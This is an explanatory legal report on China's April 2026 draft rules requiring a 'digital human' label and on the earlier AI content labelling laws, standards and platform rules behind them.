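# China's proposed "digital human" label: the April 2026 draft rules and the labelling laws behind them

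## Digital humans and how China regulates online services

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for "digital virtual humans" (digital humans), which are figures on a screen that look and act like people. The draft is titled the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (the Draft Measures). Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) gives the main proposals. All virtual human content would carry a prominent "digital human" label. Digital humans could not offer "virtual intimate relationships" to anyone under 18. Nobody could build a digital human from another person's personal information without that person's consent, or use a digital human to get past an identity check. The public had until 6 May to comment.

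The label is the proposal that most people would notice. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists entertainment, livestreaming, customer service, education and influencer culture among the fields the draft covers. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide to the draft for retailers, the lawyer 黄 says shoppers would see the label on the video app Douyin, the shopping sites JD.com and Tmall, WeChat's video channels and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. When a synthetic host was selling a product, the words "digital human" (数字人) would stay in the picture for as long as the host was on screen.

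### What counts as a digital human

The draft rules define a digital human as a virtual figure in a non-physical world, created with computer graphics, digital image processing or AI and driven by either a real person or computation. The figure simulates human appearance and has traits such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality. The lawyer Xiangxiang Ma (2026) translates the definition into English in *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*.

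The word "or" in the definition makes AI only one of the permitted techniques. A figure that animators built with ordinary graphics software can therefore qualify, as can one whose every word and gesture comes from a live actor. The figure must, however, look human. Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes* equates digital humans with AI chatbots and mentions ChatGPT, which seems too broad because a window of text doesn't simulate anyone's appearance. The definition also excludes robots, because they exist in the physical world, although one newspaper ran the Reuters story under a photograph of a humanoid robot.

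How human the figure must look is less clear. 黄 counts cartoon characters, mostly brand-owned mascots, as one type of digital human. That reading is more natural for a drawn singer with a human body than for a talking cat.

### Making and driving the figure

Making a digital human starts with its face and body. In the traditional method, artists build a three-dimensional model and rendering software turns it into lifelike pictures, as *AI 虚拟数字人从入门到精通*, a beginners' textbook from Tsinghua University Press, explains. The newer method is what Chinese law calls deep synthesis, which means using generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. *虚拟数字人系列之六* (段, 徐 and 王, 2022) names two common tools. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short numerical code and learns to rebuild the image from it. A generative adversarial network trains one program to produce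 images and another to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Studios can use either tool to give the figure a real person's face or an invented one.

A digital human's voice may be an actor's, a stock synthetic voice or a clone. Voice-cloning software learns a speaker's timbre and speech habits from recordings and can then read out any text in that voice.

In a person-driven digital human, a performer moves the figure. Motion-capture equipment records the performer's expressions and movements, and software maps them, together with the speech, onto the figure in real time. A-SOUL, a Chinese virtual girl group that debuted in 2020, works like this, with a hidden performer behind each member. The draft has a provision for these performers. In an interview with 王 (2026), in *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案*, Sun Mingxi, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, says it protects their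 labour rights.

Software controls a computation-driven digital human without a performer, either by generating its speech and movements or by following a prewritten script. Tsinghua University's *China sees wide application of digital humans* describes Ai Wenwen, a guide that the National Museum of China built with the technology company Tencent. It introduces visitors to the museum's 1.4 million objects and expands its knowledge through machine learning. To hold a conversation, the software must detect when the visitor has stopped speaking, produce an answer, voice it, match the lips to the sound and stop talking if the visitor interrupts. 黄 advises retailers to test each of these functions before they buy, since a badly synchronised or slow figure may mislead customers as well as annoy them.

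Either software or a live performer can control a digital human, whether or not it looks like a real person. 黄 considers the legal risk highest when a three-dimensional, interactive figure has a real person's likeness and a live performer controls it, presumably because both the person portrayed and the performer may have rights in the result.

### What businesses use them for

Companies began using digital humans in sales and advertising early. 何, 宋 and colleagues (2022), in *虚拟数字人系列之四*, trace brands' interest to a run of celebrity scandals, after which companies hoped that a virtual idol would never disgrace them. Meanwhile, merchants tried virtual hosts in livestream sales to cut costs. The best-known idols include invented characters such as Luo Tianyi and AYAYI, and doubles of living stars. Retailers also used digital humans as customer-service agents on their websites and apps.

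The state has encouraged much of this. Deng's *Digital humans make their mark in real life* (2023) reported that in October 2021 the National Radio and Television Administration announced a plan to use virtual presenters more widely in news, weather and variety programmes. In June 2026, two months after the CAC published its draft, a development zone in Beijing gave an AI-powered idol named Yuri a "Digital Artist Card" under a pilot scheme for commercial performances, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026).

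Digital humans are commercially attractive because they can work around the clock, need little training and are cheap to copy. The law professor 陈 (2026) makes these points in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* and adds that large AI models and better motion capture have lowered production costs. AI CERTs' *China Draft Strengthens Personal Likeness Rights* (2026) puts the Chinese market above RMB 33.92 billion, roughly $5 billion, and credits the market researcher iiMedia. This figure is useful only as an order of magnitude, because it is second-hand and such estimates vary widely with what they include.

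### The harms that officials cite

*Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) lists impersonation of public figures, fraud and misleading advertising first among its concerns. 王 adds the "revival" of dead people, which means building a talking figure of someone who has died. The draft would require anyone doing this to respect the wishes the person had in life and would forbid them from infringing the rights of close relatives.

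The evidence is most concrete for impersonation. Legal Daily's *为数字角色"建档"破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026) describes AI-made drama series whose makers copy the faces of stars and the voices of well-known actors, then use the resulting characters to attract viewers and sell goods. In March 2026, more than twenty voice actors from one dubbing company issued a joint statement against the theft of their voices. Producers can make the same kind of series lawfully by licensing a performer's digital double or by creating a character that isn't modelled on a real person.

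Officials' warnings about fraud and false promotion are based mostly on what the technology could do. Li Qiangzhi, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told 王 that confusion about who is on the screen makes fraud and false advertising easier, and that a digital human can nudge people into spending in less obvious ways than traditional advertising does. Du Cuilan, deputy director of the national internet emergency response centre, worries about digital humans that see patients or recommend shares. These dangers are plausible, but neither official says how many cases there have been, and both were speaking in support of the draft.

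It is also difficult to assign responsibility for advertising by digital humans. 何 and colleagues point out that a digital human is not a legal person and so cannot be an "endorser" under China's Advertising Law. If a virtual host makes false claims about a product, liability has to fall on the advertiser, the publisher or perhaps the real person whose likeness the host has.

A label would help with only some of these problems. It would help keep people from mistaking a digital human for a live person, which 黄 thinks is especially likely in shops, where companies make their figures as lifelike and friendly as they can to sell more. It would do little to stop people from using someone's face without permission. Legal Daily quotes viewers who complained that the male lead in series they knew were AI-made looked like a certain star. Knowing the series were AI-made did not stop the star's likeness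 from being taken without permission. Swindlers also won't label their fakes voluntarily. The draft therefore also includes rules on consent and prohibited uses.

### How Chinese rules rank

The label requirement would add to the rules that the CAC and other agencies have issued since 2022. A document's legal force depends on who issued it and in what form.

| Type of document | Who issues it | Example |
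|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Measures on internet information services (2000) |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and similar bodies, by numbered order | Deep Synthesis Provisions (2022) |
| Normative document | Usually the same bodies, by notice | Labelling Measures (2025) |
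| Mandatory national standard | The state standards authorities | GB 45438-2025 |
| Draft for comment | The body that is preparing a rule | Draft Measures (2026) |

Each document's legal form shows in how it was issued. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), listed in the table as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, was issued as Order No. 12 under the names of the heads of the CAC and two ministries. The general rules on labelling AI content, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were issued with a notice from four departments (English translations of the title vary; this report calls them the Labelling Measures). A normative document of this kind still matters to companies, but it depends on the laws and rules above it, which its first article names. A mandatory standard is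 outside this hierarchy and supplies technical detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025, specifies what the labels look like and took effect on the same day as the Labelling Measures, 1 September 2025.

The title of a Chinese legal document is not a reliable sign of its rank. The word 办法, "measures", appears in the names of the State Council's regulation on internet information services, the Labelling Measures and the Draft Measures. The fines in the Draft Measures are a better sign of their rank. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a normative document cannot create a penalty, but a departmental rule can create fines up to a ceiling. The State Council set that ceiling in 2021 at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for harmful violations that involve life and health or financial security. Article 24 of the draft, as Ma summarises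 it, has the same two maximum fines and reserves the higher one for harm to life and health. So the CAC seems to be preparing a departmental rule, which would outrank the Labelling Measures.

The digital human rules are still a draft and are not yet binding, so CGTN's report that AI personalities would "soon" require labelling was a forecast. The draft could also be revised and put out for comment again. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China did this with its revision of the internet information services regulation, which it had reworked after public feedback and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026).

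The Cyberspace Administration of China's Labelling Measures (also translated as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*) define two kinds of label for AI content. An explicit label is one users can plainly see or hear, such as a line of text over a video. An implicit label is a technical mark in the file's data that people do not readily notice but a platform's software can read. The proposed "digital human" notice is an explicit label.

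Two further duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly those that could sway or mobilise the public. Under algorithm filing, a company must register details of its algorithm with the CAC, including its type, where the company uses it and how the company rates its risks. For a security assessment, the company must carry out or commission a formal review of the service's risks and safeguards and report it to the authorities. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace both duties to the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The Draft Measures would extend them to digital human providers that meet the same test, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. In 黄's experience, local CAC offices interpret the test broadly, so it may cover more companies than its wording suggests.

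## The first labelling duties: the deep synthesis rules of 2022 to 2024

China regulated synthetic video before it had detailed rules on how to label it. In 2019 the CAC and two other agencies issued rules for online audio and video. In answers published that December, a CAC official warned that deepfakes were making existing risks, such as illegal content, worse. The lawyers 段, 徐 and 王 describe the clauses on generated content in those rules, and in the later rules on recommendation algorithms, as general. On 28 January 2022 the CAC published a draft devoted to deep synthesis. According to its explanatory note, reproduced in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), criminals were using the technology to spread illegal material, damage reputations and impersonate people for fraud.

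The CAC approved the final Deep Synthesis Provisions on 3 November 2022 and issued them on 25 November. They appeared on the CAC's website on 11 December, according to Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), and took effect on 10 January 2023.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The January draft was stricter about labels than the rules that followed. It required a prominent label on whatever five listed kinds of service produced, whether or not the content was likely to mislead anyone. Text needed the label near its source line, audio needed a spoken notice, and pictures, videos and virtual scenes needed the label in an obvious position. A provider that found unlabelled content had to stop transmitting it until it was labelled. Where no other law set a penalty, a provider that refused to correct a breach, or committed a serious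 one, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

The final text keeps the five kinds of service but requires the prominent label only where the public may be confused. It replaces the draft's separate instructions for each medium with a requirement to put the label in "a reasonable position or area". It also drops the fines and the order to stop transmitting unlabelled content. Article 22 leaves penalties to other laws and regulations. The final rules are stricter than the draft in one respect, because they forbid anyone to remove a label.

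Neither text explains the retreat. A plausible reason is that the draft would have required prominent labels on much harmless material, including every reply from an obviously automated chatbot.

The CAC also narrowed the group of companies that had to label. The draft counted companies that supplied technical support for deep synthesis as providers, with the same duties. The final text puts them in a separate class, "technical supporters", and its labelling articles apply only to providers. A firm that licenses its face-generation engine to a digital human studio therefore has no labelling duty of its own, although Article 15 still requires it to arrange a security assessment of the engine.

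### Articles 16 to 18

Article 16 covers everything that users generate or edit with a deep synthesis service. The provider must use technical measures to add a mark that does not interfere with the use of the content, and must keep logs as other laws require. In the draft, the purpose of the mark was to let the provider recognise and trace its own output. The final article omits that purpose, though the logs presumably still serve it. The article also doesn't specify whether the mark should be visible, so a hidden watermark or a small logo would seem to comply.

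Under Article 17, providers must use a prominent label to alert the public that content is synthetic. This duty applies when a provider offers one of the services in the table below and the service "may cause confusion or misidentification" among the public.

| Service in Article 17 | Examples in the text | Where a digital human involves it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating or editing text in imitation of a natural person | Automated conversation and writing | A virtual shop assistant or companion that answers questions |
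| Generating speech, or editing that significantly changes a person's identifying traits | Synthetic and imitated voices | A news reader voiced from text, or a host with a cloned voice |
| Generating images or video of people, or editing that significantly changes a person's identifying traits | Face generation, face replacement, control of faces and posture | The figure's face, expressions and movements |
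| Generating or editing immersive, realistic scenes | None | The virtual shop or stage around the figure |
| Any other service that generates or significantly alters content | None | Techniques that the other rows miss |

Most digital humans involve several of these services at once. In June 2022, 段, 徐 and 王 applied the draft's categories to them. They classed a face based on a real person as face replacement, an invented face as face generation, a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend's chat as text, and a virtual presenter's reading as speech. They advised operators to pay close attention to the prominent label because a digital human combines so many techniques.

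The English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) may slightly mislead readers about the category for images, because it refers to images or video of "virtual persons". The draft used those words, but the final Chinese text refers only to persons. Under the wider wording, nobody has to decide whether a digital double of a living actor is a "virtual" person.

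Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it. The last row of the table is so broad that this rule probably covers little beyond minor edits, such as repairing an old photograph. It may also cover a service in the table that is unlikely to confuse anyone, but the wording is unclear.

Article 18 prohibits any organisation or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks and labels that Articles 16 and 17 require. It is the only one of the three that binds the people who use a digital human as well as the company behind the tool.

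### Who has to label, and when

If a merchant rents a virtual host from a software company and streams on a shopping app, the software company is the provider and has to add the label. The merchant is a "user", who must not tamper with the label but need not add one if it is missing. The app has no labelling duty unless it supplied the tool, and nothing in Articles 16 to 18 requires it to look for unlabelled hosts. Some press coverage described a much wider duty than the one in Article 17. Music Business Worldwide's *After China's Government moves to regulate AI* said that anyone who creates audio, video or text with generative AI had to label it.

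The division works less well when there is no separate software company. A merchant that builds its own host and runs it on its own website may itself be the provider, but Article 23 defines a provider only as an organisation or individual that provides deep synthesis services. If the merchant used a foreign program whose maker offers no service in China, perhaps nobody had to label the result.

The confusion test poses a different problem, because the Provisions don't specify which kind of mistake counts or how many people have to make it. A drawn singer such as Luo Tianyi is unlikely to pass for a living woman, while a photorealistic sales host easily could. A lifelike figure with a performer behind it falls between the two. Its viewers correctly think that a person is talking to them but are mistaken about whose face they see. In practice the provider has to judge first, often before it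 knows how a customer will use the figure. The use matters because the same talking doctor might be harmless in a comedy sketch but seriously misleading in an advertisement for pills.

The test does have some merit, because people would soon stop noticing prominent notices if every retouched picture and cartoon carried one. That is a reason to exempt obviously artificial content, but not to leave the decision to the company least able to see the context in which it finally appears.

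Even where the duty clearly applies, Article 17 does not specify the label's wording, size or duration. A provider could write "synthetic", "AI-generated" or "virtual presenter", and could show the words for the whole broadcast or only at the start. On a livestream, a label shown only at the start would be nearly useless, since viewers who joined later would never see it. Regulators could argue that such a label was not prominent, but they had no minimum size or duration to cite and no fine in the Provisions themselves. Their most direct power, under Article 21, is to require a provider to suspend updates or new registrations if they find a serious information security risk.

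### Figures that performers control

It is unclear whether the Provisions apply to figures that artists model by hand and performers move, such as the members of the virtual girl group A-SOUL. The definition in Article 23 covers technology that uses "generative and synthesis algorithms", and gives deep learning and virtual reality as examples. Ordinary rendering software and motion capture don't obviously fit, since they reproduce an artist's model and a performer's movements. If the performer speaks in an unaltered voice, the speech isn't synthetic either.

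The best argument for including such figures is a change to the definition's list of techniques. The draft's last item covered only virtual scenes, with three-dimensional reconstruction as its example. The final version adds digital simulation as an example and extends the item to "digital characters", which suggests that the CAC had such figures in mind. 段, 徐 and 王 also classify a person-driven digital human's movements as posture control, one of the examples in Article 17.

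Their reading is reasonable, but it is based on the draft, which defined posture control as manipulating the physical movements of people in images or videos. That sounds more like altering footage of someone than animating a model. The final text leaves the term undefined. A company could also argue that each technique on the list must still involve a generative or synthesis algorithm, because the list gives examples of deep synthesis.

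Whether a person-driven figure falls within the definition of deep synthesis then depends largely on the equipment. A figure with a generated face or a converted voice would, and one probably would if a neural network works out the performer's pose from a camera image and redraws the figure to match. A figure with none of these arguably falls outside the definition. The April 2026 draft would avoid the dispute because its definition of a digital human doesn't depend on AI.

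### The generative AI measures and a guide to the label's form

Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 12 of the measures requires providers to label generated images, video and other content in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It sets no format of its own and seems to adopt the confusion test along with the rest of Article 17 of those provisions.

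The measures did, however, change who counts as a provider. Article 22 includes companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface, which lets another company's software use the model. A firm that supplies the model behind other businesses' digital humans through such an interface has a labelling duty under the measures, even if the Deep Synthesis Provisions would have treated it as a technical supporter. But Article 2 exempts companies that use generative AI without offering a generative service to the public in China. A brand that made a virtual spokeswoman with an in-house model and published only the finished advertisement would apparently be exempt.

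The national standards committee for information security wrote guidance on the label's form. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) records that the committee published a draft guide on 8 August and took comments for only three days. In the draft, the committee asked for words such as "AI-Generated" to stay on display wherever a service presented generated content.

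The final guide followed on 25 August. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023) gives the guide's main specifications. A tool should show a constant notice on the screen that displays its output. Images and videos should contain the words "Generated by AI" or similar, preferably in a corner, and the text should fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels tall. In a phone video 1,920 pixels tall, 20 pixels is about 1% of the height, so a label of that height could still be easy to overlook.

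Two other parts of the guide matter for digital humans. If a service passes from a person to AI and users might not realise, it should tell them in a text or voice notice. This would apply to a customer-service figure controlled by an employee during the day and by software at night. Generated video should also contain a hidden watermark with at least the provider's name. Any continuous five seconds of the video should contain the complete watermark, so that even a short clip would show where it came from.

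Inside Privacy described it as uncertain how regulators would enforce the rules against the different companies involved. The guide advised on good practice, and formats became binding only in 2025 with the Labelling Measures, which start from the list of services in Article 17.

### The platforms' own rules

By then Douyin, the largest of the platforms to act early, had gone further than the law. On 9 May 2023 it announced 11 rules for AI-generated content, which South China Morning Post's *TikTok's Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content* describes as based on the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Unlike the Provisions, Douyin's rules put the labelling duty on creators, livestream hosts, merchants and advertisers, who had to use a label that the platform supplied (Dou, 2023, *China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI*). Publishers were also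 responsible for the consequences of their content, however they had made it.

Douyin's rules no longer made confusion a condition of the duty to label, only a reason for extra care. Global Times' *Short video platform Douyin initiates 11 rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2023) says that publishers should label AI content "particularly in confusing scenarios". Douyin also called for a common metadata standard so that other platforms could recognise generated files. An employee of a large internet company told the newspaper that the platforms' rules were stricter than the state's so far. The economist Pan Helin welcomed the initiative but wondered how Douyin would penalise people who ignored it.

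Douyin had separate rules for digital humans. Anyone who streamed with a virtual figure, or built an account around one, had to register the figure with Douyin and verify their real name. A registered figure could appear in a livestream only if a real person was driving it and interacting with viewers in real time, which ruled out fully automated hosts, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Douyin Releases 11 Regulations about AIGC on Its Platform*. Douyin therefore allowed in livestreams only the kind of digital human that the Deep Synthesis Provisions were least certain to cover. Its own labelling rule applied to "AI-generated" content, which might not include a hand-modelled figure driven by a live performer.

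The rules did not stop abuse. On 27 March 2024 Douyin issued a five-point notice after finding accounts that used AI-made virtual humans to publish improper content. Yicai Global's *Chinese TikTok Cracks Down on Inappropriate AI Content* describes virtual foreigners who said they wanted to live in China and marry a Chinese citizen, and other figures who used love songs to draw viewers into private chats, some of which led to fraud. Others offered financial tips to sell courses. Douyin said it would use technology to find such videos, remove the accounts' followers and ban the accounts. The notice mostly repeated the duties to label, register and verify from May 2023, which suggests that many account owners had been ignoring them.

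Douyin later reported that views of improper speech on the platform fell 63% during 2024 (Huanqiu, *抖音发布2024治理报告*, 2025). The figure covers everything from staged videos to paid trolls, so it is not evidence that labels on digital humans worked.

Other platforms made different choices. In May 2023, Xiaohongshu was already labelling images it suspected were AI-made, without waiting for the publisher to declare them. Le reported in *Tencent's WeChat breaks ranks to ban digital influencers in live streaming* that WeChat's video platform had drafted a ban on AI-powered hosts in livestreams, while the leading livestreaming platforms still allowed them. A merchant could therefore find the same virtual host banned on one app and have to register it on another.

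## The 2025 labelling measures and their technical standard

The Labelling Measures made the form of AI labels binding and gave labelling duties to everyone who handles a video, from the company that generates it to the person who uploads it. The CAC and three other departments signed the Measures on 7 March 2025 and published them a week later. The departments had released a draft the previous September, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

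The core of the Measures builds on two articles of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The first paragraph of Article 17 of the Provisions lists services that may confuse the public, and Article 4 of the Measures specifies the explicit label these services must add. Article 5 of the Measures specifies that the mark required by Article 16 of the Provisions must be an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the picture and sound.

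Article 11 of the Labelling Measures requires providers to follow GB 45438-2025. Geopolitechs argues that a mandatory standard can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law itself. This is true of a label's size and duration, because the Measures require only that a notice on a video be "prominent", while the standard gives numbers for both.

### When content needs an explicit label

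Article 4 of the Measures keeps Article 17's list of services and its condition that explicit labels are required only where a service may cause confusion. A CAC official repeated this condition when answering reporters' questions about the Measures. An appendix to GB 45438-2025 gives typical cases and adds image, music and video generators to the services named in Article 17, but it too covers only services that may cause confusion. A company could therefore still argue that an obviously artificial singer needs no explicit label.

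The argument is less useful than it was, because the test limits only the generating company's duty to add an explicit label. The duty to add metadata has no such condition, and neither do the duties of platforms and people who publish AI content. If a company generates a cartoon singer with AI and leaves off the visible label, Douyin can still add a notice when the singer appears there.

The Measures are harder to apply to figures that performers control. Article 3 covers text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised "using AI technology". It omits the references to virtual reality and digital characters that let regulators argue that the Deep Synthesis Provisions covered such figures. A video of one probably needs no label unless AI produces the figure's face, voice or movements.

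### What the label looks like

The table combines the requirements of the Measures and the standard.

| Content | Position of the explicit label | Form | Minimum size or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | None, but it must be legible |
| Sound | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Spoken words or a set rhythm | None |
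| Image | Edge or corner | Words | Text height of 5% of the shortest side |
| Video | Edge or corner of the opening frame; middle and end optional | Words | Text height of 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later display optional | Words | Text height of 5% of the shortest side |
| Interactive screen, such as a chat window | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Words | Continuous display, with no minimum size |

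The words must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, along with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. The shortest label that qualifies is probably "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). A provider that had been using "virtual presenter" or just "synthetic" under Article 17 would have had to change its label.

These words indicate that AI was used, but not which part of the content is artificial. A video of a real presenter in front of a generated backdrop can carry the same "AI生成" label as a video of a generated presenter, so viewers cannot tell from the label whether the person on screen is real.

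Under the standard, an audio label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". A spoken notice must be at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, defended the rhythm in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), writing that some recordings are too short for a spoken notice or otherwise unsuited to one. But the rhythm helps only listeners who know what it stands for. The standard also doesn't specify whether a video with a synthetic voice needs a sound label as well as a written one. If a written label is enough, someone who listens to an AI newsreader without watching the screen gets no notice.

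The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a video to carry a notice on its opening frame and around the player. The Chinese text and the English version both join the two places with "and". The technical standard's rules for video specify a size and duration only for the label in the picture.

Digital humans that hold conversations are harder to classify. In spoken exchanges with an automated assistant, the "start" and "end" of the sound are the start and end of each round of conversation. A talking shop assistant would have to repeat its notice in every round, unless the company kept a constant notice on the screen instead, as most would presumably prefer. But Article 4 allows the on-screen notice only for text and sound. The assistant's moving face looks more like video, which needs a label inside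 the picture only on the opening frame. Neither document specifies which rule applies to a face that software generates live in response to a customer.

Livestreams have no rule of their own either. Article 4 requires services it doesn't list to add a prominent notice suited to their own features, but it sets no duration for that notice.

The CAC official explained that stricter rules for particular industries take precedence over these general ones. Since 1 September 2026, for example, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas have had to put a notice in an obvious position in every episode, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

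### The label inside the file

The implicit label is a short text string in one of the file's metadata fields, whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). GB 45438-2025 divides the string into seven parts.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that generated the content |
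| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generating company |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the content |
| PropagateID | That platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

A company that generates a video of an AI presenter enters 1 under Label and gives its own name and content number as both producer and propagator. A platform that later distributes the video enters its own details as propagator. Each file may contain only one such label, so each platform's details replace those of the previous propagator. Yu explains that recording every platform would make tracing easier but add to the costs of transmission, storage and processing.

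Suppose a video of a fake doctor recommending pills spreads from Xiaohongshu to Weibo and then to Douyin. If the metadata survives, the copy on Douyin identifies Douyin and the company whose tool generated the doctor, but it no longer shows that the video was on Xiaohongshu or Weibo. To trace the whole route, investigators would have to ask the platforms for their own records.

The names and codes need a common format so that one company's software can read another's labels. The national cybersecurity standards committee's coding rules for providers were approved on 14 March 2025, the day the Measures came out, according to a CAC announcement on zgm.cn (2025). Guides for individual file types came later. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) dates the final video guide to 28 August, four days before the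 duties took effect and two months after the committee opened a draft for comment in June. The guide shows where to store the label in MP4, MOV and four other formats, with examples that use common editing tools. It was one of six guides, which also covered protecting metadata and detecting AI content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

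Metadata takes little work to add, but it is easily lost. Recording the screen while a video plays creates a new file without the label. A digital watermark, which hides the information in the picture itself, can survive screen recording, but Article 5 only encourages watermarks and the standard sets no requirements for them. The binding rules are weaker on watermarks than the voluntary guide of August 2023.

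The CAC deliberately chose the weaker option. A CAC official told reporters that watermarking might raise companies' costs or was still technically difficult, and Yu adds that many small and medium-sized sites lack the skills for it. A company can partly compensate by using the reserved parts of the metadata for a digital signature, which would reveal whether someone had altered the label. The signature is optional, and it would not help if someone removed the metadata.

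### How a platform decides which notice to show

Article 6 of the Measures gives distribution platforms their own labelling duty. Yicai Global's *China’s New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect* names Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili as examples of platforms that must comply.

1. The platform provides a labelling tool and reminds the uploader to declare any AI content.
2. It checks the file's metadata for an implicit label. If the metadata clearly identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform adds a prominent notice around the video that it is AI-generated.
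3. If the platform finds no implicit label but the uploader has declared AI content, it adds a notice that the video may be AI-generated.
4. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it adds a notice that it suspects the video is AI-generated.
5. Whichever notice it adds, the platform also records the video's status, its own name or code and a content number in the metadata.

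If the platform finds no metadata, declaration or trace, it doesn't have to add anything.

Inside Privacy (2025) calls the three outcomes confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. The "possible" notice is odd because the uploader has already admitted using AI. A merchant who declares a synthetic sales host gets a vaguer notice than one whose file contains metadata, probably because the platform cannot verify the declaration. Shoppers don't know this and could reasonably take "may be AI-generated" to mean that the host might be a real person.

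Even more strangely, the same caution means that a platform must describe a video as only suspected of being AI-generated when the words "AI-generated" appear in the picture but the file has no metadata or declaration. It is also unclear what a platform should do with a file that another platform has already marked 2 or 3, because the metadata would not "clearly" identify the content as AI-generated and Article 6 has no separate instruction for such files. It would be sensible for the platform to pass on the same status.

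Lawyers and officials describe the duty to detect AI content differently. Inside Privacy summarises Article 6 as requiring platforms to have mechanisms to detect AI content. Yu writes that detection is not mandatory, because platforms differ in their ability to do it, and that the system relies instead on uploaders' declarations and whatever traces the platforms identify. The wording of Article 6 supports Yu. A platform must check the metadata, but it has to add a "suspected" notice only once it has detected something. A platform that ran no detection software would rarely have to add the notice and would not obviously be breaking the rule.

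Detection is not mandatory, which is a weakness when deception is deliberate. A scammer using a cloned face will remove the metadata and declare nothing, so only detection could lead to a notice. Making detection mandatory would cause other problems, because the software makes mistakes and a small platform with a poor detector might label videos of real people "suspected AI".

### Copies without an explicit label

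Article 9 lets a provider supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it. For instance, a film studio might want footage of a synthetic newsreader, without a caption, to play on a television in the background of a scene. The provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. It must then keep logs, including a record of who received the content, for at least six months.

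Users who receive unlabelled content under the exception must still declare it as AI content and add an explicit label before they release it to the public, the official said in the CAC's answers. Article 9 applies only to explicit labels, and the provider must still put the implicit label in the metadata. A platform that receives the unaltered file should therefore recognise it and add a notice. If the studio edits the shot into a longer film and the editing software discards the metadata, the platform will depend on the studio's declaration.

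The rule is stricter for ordinary downloads. When a service offers a download, copy or export function, the provider must make sure that the file itself contains an explicit label that meets the requirements. A notice next to the player on the provider's website is not enough, because the downloaded file doesn't include it.

The six-month minimum may be too short. An advertisement with a synthetic presenter can run for longer, and if a complaint arrives in the eighth month, the provider may already have lawfully deleted the record of who received the clean copy.

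### App stores, uploaders and people who remove labels

Article 7 requires app stores to ask the developer of each new app whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, to check the developer's material on labelling. It doesn't specify whether a store must test the labels or may just read the documents. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required stores to check whether such apps had completed their security assessments and filings. Under Article 12, developers must also submit similar labelling material to the authorities when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

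Under Article 10, people who publish AI content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. This partly closes the gap in the earlier rules for a brand that makes a virtual spokeswoman with an in-house model. The brand becomes a user when it uploads the finished advertisement to Douyin or Xiaohongshu, and has to declare the AI content. If it shows the advertisement only on its own website, Article 10 doesn't obviously apply.

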